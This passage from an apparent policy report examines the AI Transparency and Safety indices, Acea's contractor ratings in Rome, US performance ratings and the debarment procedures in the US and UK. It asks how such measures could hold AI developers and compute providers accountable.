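Something important changed each time, and in 2024 it was the source of the evidence. Newly disclosed information earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) say in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the index "likely contributes" to such improvements. That claim is fair for disclosure, since the companies released the information in reports requested for the index.

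In 2025 the researchers raised the standard for several indicators and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall from 58. This estimate doesn't adjust for the higher standards or for the five companies that had left the table since 2024.

Some companies did become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) explains that Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, had not published a technical report for its main model, Llama 4. Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained. Wan and colleagues mention that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, when it still came third of 13.

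Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two among the six companies rated in all three editions. Their early high rank evidently didn't give them enough reason to stay open. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, raised their scores considerably.

Stanford CRFM says the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Part of that drop comes from a longer list of companies, many of them new to the index. But the 2024 improvement depended on companies voluntarily filling in a form, so it was likely to fade when they stopped.

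(One member of the index's advisory board is Daniel Ho, who led the re-analysis of the Los Angeles restaurants, so the researchers have at least one adviser who knows how such results go wrong.)

### The AI Safety Index since 2024

Anthropic has come first in every edition of the AI Safety Index. Its grade rose only slightly, from C in late 2024 to C+ in July 2026, and the institute changed its indicators and panel over that period.

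The largest changes in rank in 2026 were further down the table. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with describing risks in more detail in its safety framework and with paying outsiders who find catastrophic flaws. It lists no progress for xAI.

Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. Seven months later, Meta answered and xAI didn't. Meta's grade rose only slightly, from a D to a D+, and the ranking can't show whether Meta became safer or just told the reviewers more about itself.

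The most important change was for the worse. According to the institute, the top four companies in the table (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger levels. Some now make the promise depend on what competitors do.

The top four companies could retreat on safety without losing their places because the others had even weaker safety records. A ranking puts little pressure on a company that is well ahead, and Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 in July 2026. Anthropic's overall grade also hardly changed, though an absolute grade should put more pressure on a leading company than a ranking does. Competition between the companies probably influenced these decisions far more than anything a reviewer might write. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun,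 reports that the institute fears the retreat will push other companies to lower their standards too.

### Has a grade changed a company?

The best-documented cases are narrow ones in which the rater asked for something specific and could see whether it got it. Developers published new information in 2024 because the Transparency Index asked for it, and Wan and colleagues say that companies also set up internal procedures for answering. Compute providers fixed flaws after SemiAnalysis demonstrated them and set a deadline.

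The evidence for the AI Safety Index is thinner. Max Tegmark, who runs the organisation that publishes the index, told Kulp that companies had improved over time and gave Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he says the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies now take part. He doesn't name a company that changed a decision because of it. Participation has also stalled. Five of eight companies answered the survey in December 2025, and five of nine did in July 2026.

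A company can also respond to a bad grade by attacking the rater. Mistral told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and control its open models, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. It announced no changes. Axios also reported that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several of its reviewers share its worries. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but a company with an F can easily cite it when journalists ask about the grade.

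Even if a company improves after a bad grade, the grade may not be the reason. Scores depend partly on luck, so a company that does unusually badly in one edition tends to do better in the next without changing anything. Lawsuits, scandals and new managers can also lead to better safety practices over the same months. In Los Angeles, a coincidence looked convincing, but researchers could compare the county with dozens of ungraded ones. The AI Safety Index picks companies because they are among the most capable, which leaves hardly any similar ungraded companies for comparison.

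Safety frameworks are a good example of the difficulty. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, as it had urged, but it also noted approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had also received public grades in December 2025, and none had published a framework seven months later. That suggests the law influenced companies more than the grades did. The comparison is weak, though, because the Chinese companies work under different rules at home, and Mistral, which is based in the European Union, hadn't published a framework either.

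## Using scores to award contracts

A published grade works only if customers, managers or journalists react to it. A buyer can make that reaction automatic by including the score in the rule for awarding a contract, so that a supplier with a bad record has to charge less to win. Many private companies rate their suppliers, but hardly anyone has measured whether it helps. The best evidence comes from an electricity company in Rome, where ratings seem to have worked very well. The US government has graded its contractors for longer, with less apparent benefit.

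### Acea and its contractors

Acea supplies power and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. It hires contractors to maintain its grid and street lights, and used to choose them on price alone. The contracts included penalties for bad work, but Acea never enforced them because the Italian courts were so inefficient. In 2007, after deadly accidents, its managers decided to rate the contractors. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) studied the results in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*. They also helped design the scheme, so they are not fully independent.

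Acea listed 136 things that an inspector could check at a work site, such as whether the materials matched the contract, whether the machinery met legal standards and whether the crew followed the safety rules. Each item got a 1 if the contractor complied and a 0 if it didn't. Inspectors skipped whatever they couldn't check that day, so an average audit covered 34 items. Each item had a weight between 2 and 10, and a contractor's rating was its weighted share of passes over the previous 12 months:

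$$R = \frac{\sum_j u_j p_j}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is a mark of 1 or 0, $u_j$ is the weight of that item, and both sums run over every mark the contractor received in the period.

To make bribery harder, Acea randomly chose which sites to inspect each week, split its 12 auditors into random teams of three, and assigned the teams to sites at random. Giving high or low marks did not improve an auditor's pay or chances of promotion.

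The audits began on October 16, 2007. At first Acea told contractors only that it was modernising its inspections by replacing paper memos with tablet computers. On December 20 it revealed that the ratings would soon count in its auctions. At four more meetings over the next 13 months, it told each firm its own rating privately and showed everyone the distribution of ratings. But the ratings didn't count until May 18, 2010, and then for only 36 auctions. In June 2011 Acea went back to choosing contractors on price. It kept the audits and gave inspectors the power to stop work at a site with major violations until the contractor proved it was fixing them.

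| Period | What decided an auction | Site safety items passed |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2007 | Price; contractors don't know the purpose of the audits | 31% |
| December 2007 to May 2010 | Price; contractors expect ratings to count soon | 75% |
| May 2010 to June 2011 | 75% price, 25% rating | 92% |
| June 2011 to April 2017 | Price; inspectors can stop work | 96% |

### What ten points are worth

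Under the new rule, the contract went to the firm with the highest score:

$$S = 0.75\left(1 - \frac{P}{P_{\max}}\right) + 0.25R$$

$P$ is the price the firm offers and $P_{\max}$ is the reserve price, the most Acea would pay. The part in brackets is the firm's discount.

Suppose one contractor has a rating of 90% and another 80%. The ten-point difference gives the first firm 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 more points. Each percentage point of discount from the reserve price adds 0.75 points, so the second firm needs 2.5 / 0.75, or about 3.3 percentage points more discount, to tie. If the reserve price is €500,000 and the first firm bids €400,000, the second must bid about €383,000.

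The general exchange rate, for a price weight of $\omega$, is

$$\text{extra discount needed} = \frac{1-\omega}{\omega} \times \text{gap in ratings}$$

If the rating counts for 10% of the score, a firm rated ten points below its competitor has to offer an extra 1.1 points of discount to make up the gap. If the rating counts for half, the firm has to offer an extra ten. A buyer can use this calculation to check whether a weight is large enough to matter. Say a ministry buys email assistants under Acea's rule, with a reserve price of €1 million, and Brackwater's safety rating is 20 points below its competitor's. Closing the gap would let Brackwater charge about €67,000 more and still win. If closing it costs €100,000, one such contract wouldn't pay for the work, but two would. This is a large part of why ratings work better for buyers who award contracts often.

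The weight also has no effect unless the ratings differ. By early 2011 almost every bidder for Acea's contracts had a rating above 76%. The average rating was about 88%, and the average winner's was 90%. A two-point lead is worth only 0.7 points of discount, so the ratings had already had most of their effect and probably decided few auctions by then.

### What happened on the work sites

Before the December announcement, contractors passed about 25% of the items that auditors checked. The pass rate rose above 80% before the first auction under the new rule, then settled at about 90%, where it remained in 2017, when the data end. Every group of contractors improved. Those that seldom won contracts scored higher than frequent winners, as one might expect if the cheapest bidders had been cutting corners.

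These figures have no control group because nobody else was scoring contractors on the same 136 items, so Andreyanov and colleagues rely on timing. They ran a statistical test that searches a series for sudden changes without a date specified in advance, and it detected one at the December announcement. Contractors had already had two months of digital audits by then, with little improvement, so knowing they were being watched was not enough to change their behaviour.

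The pattern of improvement also suggests that the announcement caused it. The most heavily weighted items went from being the most likely to fail an audit before the announcement to the most likely to pass afterwards. Contractors also did better on items they could fix within a month, such as helmets and warning signs, than on slower ones such as machinery. They were evidently reading the formula and acting on it. That helps a buyer who has chosen the right weights, but contractors who only wanted to look good would have done the same.

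### Why the blackouts matter

We can't tell from Acea's marks alone whether contractors gamed them. A crew might have put on helmets only when the inspectors' car arrived, or shifted time from unmarked work to marked work. Inspectors might also have become more lenient once the marks mattered.

Blackouts provide an outside check on the scores. They weren't among the 136 items, and the national regulator collects the figures for all low-voltage distributors. A crew also can't prevent blackouts just by appearing careful during an hour's inspection, because a badly made cable joint may fail long after an inspector has passed it.

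Compared with other Italian distributors, Acea had fewer blackouts after 2007, and its customers spent less time without power in the longer ones. Planned power cuts became more common, probably because of more maintenance. The improvement was gradual because contractors had to work on a large part of the grid before customers would notice a difference. The average customer lost about 43 fewer minutes of power a year. (Andreyanov and colleagues write "hours", but only minutes fit their estimate that the reduction was worth €6.6 million a year.) Delays and cost overruns, which the rating also didn't cover, didn't get worse.

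Acea had deliberately left its water business out of the scheme, and leaks there didn't change relative to other water companies. This makes a general improvement in Acea's management a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Only one company adopted the ratings, so any other improvement to its grid at the same time would look like an effect of the scheme. Still, this is much better evidence than the raters of AI companies have.

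The evidence is weakest on workers' safety, which was the reason for the scheme. Andreyanov and colleagues estimate a safety benefit of €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, but they don't compare accidents before and after. They use an engineers' rule of thumb called Heinrich's pyramid, which assumes one fatal accident for every 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses. They value a life at €1.62 million, so their estimate amounts to two or three lives saved every year. Yet their search of local newspapers found only four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years. The scheme very probably led to better repairs, and inspectors found much safer sites, but nobody knows how many accidents it prevented.

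### Who paid for the improvement

Better work should cost more, so the researchers compared the winning discounts in Acea's auctions with those in similar auctions held by other Italian utilities. They found no significant overall change between the announcement and the first auction under the new rule.

That average combines two opposite movements. Over about the first year, discounts grew by roughly 6% of the reserve price, so Acea got better work for less money. Only a contractor with a job could be audited and build up a rating, so firms cut their prices to get jobs. Once nearly everyone had a high rating, discounts shrank by about the same amount. Discounts rose to around 30% when the new rule took effect, but they rose at the other utilities too, so the rule may have contributed little to the rise. Even under the researchers' worst-case assumptions, the extra cost to Acea was about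 €2.2 million a year, a third of what they think the avoided blackouts were worth.

An earlier version of the study (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini 2016) argued that the main benefit came from stopping contractors from slacking once they had won. The 2023 version adds an explanation of why the buyer didn't have to pay for this. In the usual theory of auctions, firms differ only in their costs, and a buyer who asks for quality ends up paying for it. If firms also differ in quality, the result can change, because careful but expensive firms can now compete with cheap but careless ones. The competition becomes closer, and the winner keeps less profit.

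The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary firms. When only price counts, the winner could on average afford a discount of 67%, but it offers 33% and keeps the other 33% as profit. When price and quality count equally, the winner is slightly less efficient and could afford only 62%, but it offers 38% and keeps 23%. The buyer therefore gets better quality at a lower price.

The estimated effect in the real auctions is smaller: the 25% weight on ratings cut the winner's profit by about 12%, or €1,100 a contract, and left Acea's price practically unchanged. This estimate leaves out whatever contractors also spent on improving their ratings. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from a model fitted to 34 auctions, but lower profits and this extra spending would explain why contractors disliked a system under which they were doing much better work.

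### Why Acea gave it up

Contractors objected strongly, and the scheme also had a legal problem. Italian and European Union rules allow a public buyer to score the quality of a bid, but the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the buyer should not score characteristics of the bidder, such as its past performance. The worry is that a buyer could use the ratings to favour local firms. Lawyers still disagree about whether a rating based on measurable, independently verifiable items might be allowed. Acea's own staff were nervous about it, and a new management team that hadn't designed the scheme ended it.

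Compliance stayed at about 90% for the next six years. The improvement outlasted the reward, perhaps because contractors had changed how they managed their sites, as Acea's managers believe. But the inspectors' new power to stop work must have helped too, because an idle crew costs a contractor money immediately, while a lower rating does so only if the contractor narrowly loses a later auction. Acea never stopped inspecting, so its experience doesn't show that a buyer can stop checking once suppliers have improved.

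### The American report cards

The US government records its contractors' performance ratings in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS). A notice in the Federal Register (2011), the government's official journal, proposed one five-level scale for all agencies, and the final rule in the Federal Register (2013) added tables defining the ratings. *What's Changed in Past Performance Evaluation* (Hayes, 2026) lists them as Exceptional, Very Good, Satisfactory, Marginal and Unsatisfactory.

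Each agency decides who writes the reports, and if it hasn't, the contracting officer must write them. According to the journalist Cogan Schneier, the writer must let everyone involved contribute, from technical staff to the people who use the product. The contractor then sees the report and, according to Hayes, has 14 days to comment on it, after which it can still appeal.

The rules themselves push grades upward. A contractor that meets all its requirements must receive at least Satisfactory, which is reasonable but leaves only two of the five grades for contractors that fall short. An official who wants to give either of those two must identify the problems the contractor struggled with and describe how they affected the government.

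Officials have other reasons to avoid giving low marks besides the appeals that Kelman regrets. His Brookings article says that people find it painful to give bad news, that some fear a contractor's failure will reflect on them, and that agencies are short of staff to manage contracts. For *The Efficacy of the Government's Use of Past Performance Information*, Hawkins (2014) interviewed eight people who rate contractors for one branch of the armed forces. One said that contractors put so much pressure on the wording that reports get "watered down", and another dismissed many reports as "fluff". A third thought that many ratings could have been lower if the government had "had its act together". An official whose own agency gave late or confusing instructions may be reluctant to write a critical report because the contractor could respond by pointing out the agency's mistakes.

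Hawkins also cites a 2009 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The review found that officials often inflated ratings to avoid conflict, and estimated that only 31% of the contracts that needed a report had a completed one. The missing reports could be as serious a problem as the inflated ones, because officials have the most reason to skip a report when it would be negative. Nobody seems to have measured the amount of inflation. Hawkins calls its extent unknown, and Kelman bases his remark that ratings seldom separate the bidders on what contracting officials tell him.

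The system may still do some good. Four of the six people who answered Hawkins's question about motivation thought the reports encouraged contractors to perform better, although only three of seven thought they helped predict how a contractor would perform next time. This is weak evidence, because there were only eight interviewees, all Hawkins's own contacts. But it fits the experience at Acea, where ratings changed contractors' behaviour even though the ratings hardly separated bidders in the end.

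Most ratings ended up close together in both countries. In Rome this happened because bad contractors had improved, and the blackout figures support this. In America it seems to have happened largely because officials stopped recording what they saw. A buyer who looked only at the spread of scores couldn't tell which of these causes was responsible.

Acea's method avoided much of the trouble. Its auditors answered narrow questions with a yes or no, and a contractor gains little by disputing one mark out of hundreds. The auditors also didn't need the contractor's goodwill to finish a project, as an American programme manager often does. Kelman proposes abolishing the higher-level review and letting the contractor post its reply online beside the rating. That would save officials many hours, but a contractor with an unfair mark would have to rely on the next buyer reading its reply.

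### Recording only failures

In 2025 Congress considered a more drastic change for the Defense Department. *Congress Eyes ‘Negative-Only’ Evaluation System for DOD Contractor Performance* (Edwards, August 2025) reported that both chambers' versions of the annual defence policy bill would replace the five ratings with a record of failures. According to HSToday's *House, Senate Seek to Overhaul How DOD Evaluates Contractors*, Representative Elise Stefanik sponsored the House provision, which called for an "objective, fact-based, and simplified system".

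Officials would have had to report a fixed list of events. SmallGovCon's *2026 NDAA* lists eight from the bills, including defective products, late deliveries, false claims, breaches of safety rules and significant cybersecurity failures. According to iQuasar's *Upcoming DoD CPARS Changes*, the department would have combined a contractor's events into a single score, adjusted for the value and number of its contracts.

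Scores need some adjustment for the number of contracts a firm has had. If every contract has a 5% chance of going wrong, a firm with 50 contracts has only about an 8% chance of a clean record, while an equally careful firm with one contract has a 95% chance. But the adjustment heavily penalizes small firms that are unlucky. Hayes points out that one failure is 100% of the record for a firm with a single contract and 2% for a firm with 50.

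The plan is attractive because an official can establish that a delivery was late without arguing about whether the contractor was Very Good or Satisfactory. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power already runs a similar system. Under its rules, quoted by Andreyanov and colleagues, a contractor gets a point for each breach of contract, and three points within 12 months can lead to a ban.

The plan would still have left officials with reasons to stay silent. Someone would have to report the failure and face the contractor, and without a regular report on every contract, unreported failures would be harder to notice. A contractor that officials watched closely would also look worse than one they ignored. Acea avoided this by choosing sites at random and recording passes as well as failures, so its ratings accounted for the number of checks. A record of failures also gives a supplier no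 credit for doing better than the contract requires.

Congress dropped the proposal from the defence act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The law firm PilieroMazza lists the proposed rating system among the provisions left out of the final text. Some advice to contractors is wrong on this point, including Hayes's May 2026 statement that the act had introduced the system.

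The idea doesn't appear to have returned. *Senate lawmakers bring back acquisition reforms dropped from final 2026 NDAA* (Obis) reports that the Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 revives some of the abandoned measures, such as a duty to report price increases. But *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists the contracting provisions in both chambers' bills, and none of them concerns contractor ratings. A late addition is still possible, since the act had yet to be negotiated and passed as of November 17, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026). The government is separately rewriting its general procurement rules, and *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (Wakeman, 2026) reported in June that the first formal proposals had appeared.

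### Letting newcomers in

A firm with no record is hard to score under any such rule. Giving it a zero protects established suppliers from new competition, so the buyer may pay higher prices. Giving it full marks lets a bad supplier escape its record by starting a new company.

Acea gave the average rating of the bidders in the auction to newcomers and to any contractor with fewer than seven audits in the past year. This is a sensible compromise, but a bad supplier can still benefit from looking new. If the bidders' average were 88%, a contractor rated 60% would gain 28 points by reopening under another name, which is worth about nine points of discount. Acea's basic checks on a bidder's finances and earlier experience would have stopped some contractors from doing this. A buyer could also apply a contractor's record to any company with the same owners.

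Only three new firms bid for Acea's contracts after the announcement, while 36 stopped bidding and 34 carried on, but the departures were spread over several years rather than clustered around it. The firms that left were smaller on average, but so were those that left Turin's utility, which had no such scheme. The number of bids per auction stayed at about 11 because the remaining firms bid more often. For most of this time, contracts still went to the lowest bidder, so a missing rating couldn't have kept anyone out.

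For *Past performance and entry in procurement* (2020), Butler, Carbone and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played suppliers competing on price and quality over several rounds, under different rules for rewarding past performance. Some rules discouraged new suppliers from entering, but a well-designed rule could significantly increase both entry and quality without raising the buyer's costs. Giancarlo Spagnolo worked on both this experiment and the Acea study, and the thinking behind the experiment influenced Acea's rule on averages. A simple game omits most of what keeps real firms out of a market, such as the cost of building a data centre, so the finding is mainly useful as evidence against the claim that rating suppliers always protects the established ones.

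### From power lines to AI

Andreyanov and colleagues say that a scheme like Acea's suits only buyers who hold many auctions for similar contracts. Acea awarded about 43 a year, and its auctions under the new rule attracted between 8 and 16 bidders. It was also the largest buyer in its market, so contractors could hardly ignore it. A hospital that buys one email assistant every three years has none of these advantages.

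With few bidders, the price result could easily reverse. Contractors' profits shrank in Rome because several firms with good ratings were competing. If only two AI developers bid, and one knows it leads by 20 points, it can charge almost seven points more than its rival and still win. The buyer gets the safer product, which may be what it wanted, but it pays the leader extra for being ahead rather than for improving. It might be cheaper to set a minimum standard for both bidders and then have them compete on price.

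Awarding contracts by score suits compute providers better than AI developers. There are dozens of providers, they rent out much the same machines, and large customers come back regularly. A government department that rents chips from ten providers could pick clusters at random each month and check 30 or 40 yes-or-no items, such as whether the latest critical patch is installed and whether one test account can see another's files. The department could then make the resulting rating a quarter of each provider's score at the next tender.

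AI developers' contracts differ too much for that. Good marks for a translation tool are little help in judging an agent that can send email and spend money. The products also change faster than the records. Acea's ratings covered the previous 12 months, during which a crew's habits might change only a little, but an AI developer may replace its main model twice in that time, so its recorded failure rate can be badly out of date by the next tender.

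The developer's conduct does carry over. A buyer can record whether the company warned it before changing the model, fixed reported flaws by the agreed date, handed over logs when asked and disclosed incidents on time. These questions have yes or no answers and apply to most contracts, and a company's habits probably last longer than any one model. For the product itself, a fresh test is better than a record. The fiscal 2026 defence act moves in this direction. According to PilieroMazza, section 824 gives the Defense Department a year to issue guidance on when to accept work for private customers as past performance, how to verify it, and how to use demonstrations and tests instead when a purchase has little precedent. Many AI purchases would qualify. A test would also let a new developer prove itself, so the buyer wouldn't have to assume that it was average.

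In Europe, testing the product on offer is probably also legally safer than scoring the company's history, because the test concerns the bid rather than the bidder. The buyer would still need its own version of the blackout figures, such as the hospital's count of leaked files.

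## How a supplier is excluded and readmitted

Under a rule like Acea's, a supplier with a bad record can still win if its price is low enough. A buyer who thinks Brackwater's email assistant is too dangerous at any price has to exclude the company. A private buyer can stop buying, but a public one needs legal grounds and a procedure. Most existing procedures are aimed at fraud and bribery, so they are not well suited to excluding a supplier for a low safety score.

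### The American procedure

US agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), whose *Subpart 9.4* covers suspension and debarment. Holland & Knight's *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension And Debarment In Federal Contracting* lists the main grounds for debarment, including fraud in winning or carrying out a public contract, price-fixing, bribery, false statements and deliberate failure to perform. A catch-all covers anything else that seriously affects a contractor's present responsibility. The regulation separately lists a history of unsatisfactory performance, the closest it comes to a ground based on ratings.

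If Brackwater told an agency that its leak rate was 2% when it knew the rate was 8%, the false statement could get it debarred. If it admitted to 8%, an official would have to rely on poor performance or the catch-all ground to debar it. If somebody checks suppliers' claims, a supplier that only wants to stay eligible takes a bigger risk by lying about a safety problem than by admitting it.

The process usually starts when an auditor, investigator or contracting officer reports a problem to the agency's debarring official. The official may first send the company a "show cause" letter asking it to explain itself, which doesn't exclude it (Holland & Knight, 2026). A notice of suspension or proposed debarment excludes the company before it has replied. The company goes straight onto the exclusions list in the government's System for Award Management (SAM), which contracting officers must check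 before they award a contract.

The company then normally has 30 days to reply. The Department of Commerce's *Attachment A* (2023) reproduces the rule that the procedure should be as informal as practicable while remaining fundamentally fair. The company can argue its case in person, in writing or through a representative. If it disputes important facts that no court has settled, the agency generally must hold a hearing on them. The official can suspend a company on "adequate evidence", but can debar it only after finding that the grounds are more likely true than not.

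A suspension can last up to 12 months, or 18 if the Justice Department asks for more time, unless legal proceedings begin. Debarment should match the seriousness of the cause and generally not exceed three years, according to *9.406-4 Period of debarment*. Officials take any earlier suspension into account. A few offences have their own limits, such as up to five years for violating the rules on drug-free workplaces.

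An exclusion by one agency applies across the government and can extend to the company's managers, but it mostly stops new business. Agencies may let existing contracts run, so a department that already used Brackwater's assistant could keep using it after the debarment, even if it still leaked. A buyer mainly worried about an unsafe product also needs a contractual right to switch it off.

An excluded company can bid again when its term ends, without anyone having to confirm that it has changed. A contracting officer must then still judge whether it is responsible, as with any other bidder. The company can ask for a shorter term if it has new evidence, has new owners or managers, or has removed the cause of its exclusion.

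### Present responsibility

*Subpart 9.4* allows exclusion only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment", so the official must ask whether it is safe to do business with the company now. A company that has replaced its managers and fixed its controls after serious misconduct may therefore stay eligible, even though another may be excluded for something less serious that it did not take seriously.

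The difference is clearest when a case takes years to surface. *Avoiding Suspension and Debarment* (Ouellette, 2026) describes a settlement by Teledyne RISI, which supplied ejection seat parts to the US Navy. In early 2026 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million over allegations that some parts it supplied in 2011 and 2012 contained electronics that didn't meet the Navy's specifications. The payment concerns what allegedly happened then, whereas a debarring official would want to know how the company checks its parts today.

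The test gives an official a lot of discretion, and the regulation does not define "present responsibility". When someone asked for a definition during the latest revision, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025) cited an earlier government notice that had considered the question. A strict definition would make decisions more predictable, but it would also show companies the minimum they had to do to meet it.

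Vague standards make it easier to exclude a supplier for reasons unrelated to its fitness. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reports on a November 2026 order that lets agencies suspend or debar companies that fail to comply with it. A contractor's dealings with Congress have no obvious bearing on its fitness to do the work. In Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension and* (2026), David Robbins, a former Air Force debarring official, says a case gets complicated when the president weighs in with "an apparent conclusion". An AI developer that has criticised a government could reasonably wonder whether its next low safety score is really about safety. Fixed tests and published reasons would help it find out.

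### What the overhaul changed

The government has been rewriting the FAR since 2025 but has made few changes to the debarment rules. Robbins and Nguyen (2025), in *Suspension And Debarment*, found no major changes in the model text for subpart 9.4. (Nguyen was formerly the Environmental Protection Agency's senior debarring official.) The edition of the FAR effective from March 13, 2026 still has separate sections on debarment and suspension.

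Robbins and Nguyen are more concerned about subpart 9.1, which covers the ordinary check that contracting officers make before each award. Under the new model text, an officer who sees no "clear indication of responsibility" must reject the bidder, and the bidder has to supply the proof. They worry that this raises the risk of "de facto debarment", in which officers keep rejecting a company that no debarring official has ever excluded. The older rule also told officers to reject bidders in the absence of clear information, so the new text may mainly change the emphasis. Still, de facto debarment would be a serious problem for a company with a bad public grade. Ten officers could each reject Brackwater after reading the same newspaper article, and the company would never get the notice and hearing that a formal debarment requires.

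### How many companies, and which ones

Exclusions across a set of major agencies fell 38% in fiscal year 2025, from 415 the year before to 258, the lowest level in the ten years counted by Jenner & Block's *Suspension And Debarment*. Robbins and Nguyen call the level "shockingly low" and suggest several possible causes, including staff cuts and better behaviour by contractors. Agencies also increasingly talk to companies before sending a notice, and the figures leave out companies that fix their compliance programmes at that stage.

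The official committee that coordinates debarment across agencies counts each action separately. If an agency suspends Brackwater, proposes to debar it and then debars it in the same year, the committee records three actions, while Robbins and Nguyen record one excluded company. The committee's method suits its reports to Congress on how much agencies have done, but Robbins and Nguyen's count is more useful to a buyer who wants to know how many suppliers are excluded.

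Both trends are incomplete. The law firm's count excludes the Department of Homeland Security, where exclusions have risen slightly since 2023. It also wouldn't capture exclusions under the special rules of particular programmes. Holland & Knight report that in January 2026 the Small Business Administration suspended more than 1,000 firms, about a quarter of those in one of its contracting programmes, for missing a deadline to submit financial documents. Suspension is an efficient way to make firms submit documents, but some of these firms probably missed the deadline only because they were disorganised.

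Small American firms are excluded far more often than large ones. Robbins and Nguyen generally call a firm small if it has fewer than 100 employees or revenue under $10 million, though they admit that this classification takes some judgement. There are many more small firms to exclude, so the pattern doesn't prove that officials favour large ones. Testing that would require comparing small and large firms that had done similar things. But a large contractor can afford lawyers and a new compliance department, and an agency may need it too much to exclude it.

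A company can often avoid exclusion by reaching a settlement with the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that the FAR never requires an agency to exclude anyone, even when grounds exist. The agency can instead sign an *administrative agreement*, in which the company promises to behave in certain ways and stays eligible. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Five Takeaways from the Annual Report on Suspension Debarment* (2019), agencies signed 61 of these agreements in fiscal 2018, up from 35 in 2009. Homeland Security signed only one in fiscal 2018, although it started more than 300 exclusions, so a company's chance of getting an agreement depends partly on which agency it is dealing with.

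An agreement protects the buyer only if someone checks that the company keeps it. ExecutiveGov reports that Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed seven agreements from 2012 to early 2017 and found that the department hadn't properly documented five of them.

### The British list

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 created a central debarment list, and the regime took effect on February 24, 2025. Suppliers can be listed on mandatory grounds, which cover serious matters such as fraud, bribery and cartels, or on discretionary grounds, which include professional misconduct, environmental offences and poor performance. According to the government's guidance page, *Debarment Review Service (DRS)*, public buyers must reject a supplier listed on a mandatory ground, with limited exceptions, and may reject one listed on a discretionary ground.

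The poor performance ground is the closest either country comes to a legal route from published scores to exclusion. For contracts worth more than £5 million, the buyer normally has to set and publish at least three performance indicators, then assess the supplier against them at least once a year. Crowell & Moring's *Section 70 Transparency Is Almost Here* (2026) notes that the published notices cover missed indicators and certain breaches of contract. A low score can lead to exclusion only if the buyer has also given the supplier a proper opportunity to improve and the supplier has failed to take it.

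Suppose a ministry's contract requires Brackwater's assistant to block 99% of the attacks in a monthly test. The assistant blocks 92%, so the ministry publishes the result and gives the company three months to improve, but the figure rises only to 93%. The ministry would then have a good case for excluding Brackwater, and other public buyers could see the result. Brackwater, however, will try to get easier indicators into its next contract. If it can persuade the ministry to measure how quickly it answers support calls, it can get full marks even if its assistant still leaks files.

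The Procurement Review Unit's *Debarment Review Service* (2026) sets out how officials decide whether and when to investigate a supplier. They can investigate only if a ground may apply and the events are recent enough. To decide whether they should, they rate the case against several risk criteria. At least one must be rated high unless there is another compelling reason to go ahead. They may also drop a case for reasons that have little to do with the supplier's conduct, such as a pending merger or a ground that will expire within six months. Finally, they decide when to investigate, putting cases that affect national priorities first. The supplier normally hears nothing during this stage.

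If a minister approves an investigation, the supplier gets a notice of the grounds and how to respond. Unlike the American notice, this one doesn't put the supplier on the list. Refusing to hand over requested documents can become a mandatory ground for exclusion, so not responding is much riskier than in a voluntary survey like the AI Safety Index's.

The investigators must establish both that a ground applies and that the circumstances behind it are continuing or likely to happen again. The second part resembles the American test of present responsibility, and this is where self-cleaning comes in. The investigators consider whether the supplier:

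- took the matter seriously, for instance by paying compensation;
- changed its staff, procedures or training;
- promised further steps, and let someone verify them;
- has gone a long time without a repeat.

Brackwater could do all of this and still sell an assistant that leaks information. New managers and a training course are easy to show to an investigator, but the useful evidence would be a new test of the assistant by people the company didn't choose. The investigators can ask for one, since they can consult outside specialists and consider any other evidence they think appropriate.

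Even a supplier that fails both parts may stay off the list. Officials next consider the wider effects, including the cost of replacing the supplier and the impact on the market, essential services, investment in the UK and diplomatic relations. These considerations are sensible, but they all favour the largest suppliers. A minister then decides. The supplier has eight working days to ask a court to delay the listing, and it can also appeal. Once listed, it can apply for removal if its circumstances have materially changed or significant new information has appeared.

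The government's *Debarment Review Service (DRS)* page, last updated on June 1, 2026, links to an undated, one-page *Debarment List* with no names on it. Fitzgerald, Whittle and colleagues (2026) describe the updated procedure in a *Procurement Pulse UK* bulletin dated November 30 and mention no supplier that has been added, though that doesn't prove the list is still empty. An empty list could mean that the threat of debarment works, that investigations are slow, or that ministers are reluctant to use it.

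### A cut-off without a debarment

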